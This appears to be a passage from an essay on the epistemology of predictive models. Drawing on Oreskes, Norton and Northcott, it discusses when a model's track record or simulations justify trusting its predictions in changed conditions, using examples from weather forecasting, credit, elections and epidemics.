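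Oreskes and her co-authors also object to a common way of testing groundwater models. Modellers adjust a model to one part of the data, compare it with the rest, and call the second step "verification". The comparison usually goes badly, so they adjust the model again, which makes the second step part of the fitting. The paper cites a review of five studies that compared such models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, though five studies are too few to estimate a failure rate. Some models failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system, and others because the system had changed.

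The argument from past success concludes only that the model will probably do well, so the logical point weakens it less than it seems to. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions make a model more credible, especially if they are numerous and diverse. Their more serious challenge is that natural systems are open, meaning that influences outside the model can change. They suspect the same is true of many biological, economic and AI models.

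### Adequacy for a purpose

Another approach is to ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is valid in general. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists fitness for purpose among the ways to define a model's quality. On this view, a model is adequate if particular people, using it in a particular way and in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve a stated goal. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) gives the example of researchers who down-weighted or excluded some models in CMIP6, an international set of climate models, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

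A sound record can be irrelevant when it covers a different task from the one the model is now needed for. The Zestimate's record was for estimating what homes were currently worth, but Zillow needed to predict what they would resell for. EuroSCORE still ranked patients adequately by risk, but its estimates of their risk were no longer adequate.

Stating a model's purpose makes the similarity premise more precise but does not make it true. When nobody can test a model in the new circumstances, evaluators have to use results from other circumstances and judge how much the differences matter. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, adds that the adequacy-for-purpose approach can work badly when one group produces data and another uses them. Her example comes from research on microbes, but commercial prediction models raise a similar difficulty because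 the developer knows how it built the model and the customer knows the local conditions.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assigns developers and the authorities that use a model the job of showing that it is reliable, because the people affected by its decisions usually lack the expertise. For a model like Epic's, the developer and the hospital would both have to help show this.

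### Local facts and the similarity premise

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, explains what could support the similarity premise. He compares inferring that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is secure and the second is weak because of a chemical fact. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton argues that every sound inference from past cases depends on some such local fact.

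For credit models, one such fact was that missed payments were reported to the credit bureaus, until pandemic relief changed this for many loans. Norton concludes that people can assess and control the risk of an inference by investigating the facts behind it.

Some philosophers think this leaves too little room for the record itself. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) discusses Richard Dawid's argument that some inferences from experience are reasonable even though no local fact supports them. If Dawid is right, a thousand correct predictions from a model whose workings are hidden give some reason to trust the next one. That reason is much weaker once the user learns that conditions have changed. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that disputes about such inferences concern standards and aims as well as facts. Two lenders could agree on every fact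 about a model and still disagree about how much evidence they need before they lend.

### What simulations can add

The similarity premise is often better supported for a simulation than for a model fitted only to past data. Northcott (2017), in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, gives the example of a cannonball dropped from a tower. A physicist can apply Newton's laws to a heavier ball or another tower without a record for either, because the laws identify what affects the fall. The physicist can also work out from the laws when the prediction will fail, for example if air resistance is no longer negligible. Google Flu Trends had no comparable law connecting illness with what people search for.

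Researchers can also test parts of a simulation separately, for example by checking whether the code solves its equations correctly, and they can compare simulations built in different ways. Durán and Formanek describe two models of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other whole local populations. The models' predictions of when the epidemic would peak were very close, but the second model's estimate of the share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher. Similar results make it less likely that a finding comes from one model's peculiarities, though both models could share a mistaken assumption.

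Simulations differ less from fitted models when modellers tune them. Weather models start from the physics of moving air, but that physics does not fully determine how to represent features smaller than the model's grid. Northcott reports that forecasters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gave mountains a more realistic effective height. This change reduced one error over the Himalayas and the Rocky Mountains but made the model's winter winds less accurate across the northern mid-latitudes. The forecasters then doubled the height, which was less realistic, and kept the doubled height because the forecasts improved.

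Separate testing is also difficult, because a change that helps one version of a weather model may do nothing in the next. Forecasters therefore judge most changes by the accuracy of the whole model. To that extent, they trust the model because it has worked so far, which is also the reason for trusting a fitted model.

### A record renewed every day

Weather forecasting is one of the best cases for trusting a track record. According to Northcott, seven-day forecasts had become as reliable as three-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was using more than 10 million observations a day, and it estimated the uncertainty of each forecast by running about 50 slightly different simulations.

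A seven-day forecast issued every day can be checked against the weather 365 times a year, each time within a week, through storms, heatwaves and calm spells in every season. If the model stopped working, forecasters would soon know. Lenders wait much longer to learn whether borrowers repay, and researchers who model US presidential elections have fewer than 20 elections with good enough data.

A record of accurate week-ahead forecasts supports trust in the forecast for the coming week, but gives much less support to a projection for the end of the century. Frequent results help only if someone acts on them. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) argues that Google could largely have repaired its flu model by continually recalibrating it and adding recent official data.

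### Prediction without mechanisms

A model may deserve trust in new conditions even if people don't understand why it works, because beliefs about mechanisms are often wrong and methods that ignore mechanisms can predict better. The simple flu forecast needed no theory of influenza. Forecasters at the European centre had physical reasons to expect that the exchange of heat between ocean and atmosphere was important, but they at first left it out because adding it made the results slightly worse.

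Northcott's other example is the 2012 US presidential election. Several forecasters who combined opinion polls predicted the winner in every state and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's share of the national vote. Models based on supposed causes of election results, such as economic growth, miss the governing party's share by 2 to 3 points on average and have often picked the wrong winner. The most heavily weighted of them owes part of its accuracy to the president's approval rating, which is itself a poll result. The comparison somewhat favors the poll-based predictions, because they were made just before the vote and such predictions are less accurate when made earlier.

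Norton's own position strengthens this already strong objection to demanding a causal theory. In the introduction to a later book, Norton insists that the facts behind an inference must be true, so even a plausible belief about a mechanism supports nothing if it is mistaken.

However, a forecaster who needs no theory of the outcome may still need facts about the data. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men support a candidate, and three-quarters of the people in a poll are women. The raw result is 52.5%. If women will cast 53% of the votes, the correct figure is 50.3%. Pollsters make this adjustment using assumptions about turnout, and Northcott attributes polling errors in the British elections of 2015 and 2017 to such adjustments. Poll-based forecasts therefore also depend on a similarity premise, namely that turnout will follow the expected pattern.

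*Cutting through Complexity* (2025) likewise recommends understanding how data arise. It cites the economist Robert Lucas's warning that relationships in data may not hold after policy or incentives change.

Northcott also concedes that purely predictive models do not easily extend to new cases. Their advantage is clearest where conditions stay the same or results arrive quickly enough to correct the models. More data may not remove this limit. His *Big data and prediction* (2019) examines elections, weather, economic output and policies suggested by economic experiments, and finds that big-data methods improved predictions only a little or not at all.

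Northcott's 2025 book, which Clarke (2026) reviews in *Robert Northcott's Science for a Fragile World*, calls a relation "fragile" when scientists cannot predict it from one case to the next. The force between two electric charges always follows the same law, but the effect of a lockdown on an epidemic depends on vaccination, household size, trust in government and much else, and no available theory combines these factors. Northcott concludes that researchers have to study each case of a fragile relation in detail, though Clarke notes that the book does not explain how the evidence from a case study justifies the study's conclusions.

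The link between unemployment and loan defaults was fragile because in 2020 it depended on relief measures. A lender could study those measures directly but could not learn about them from the record of earlier recessions.
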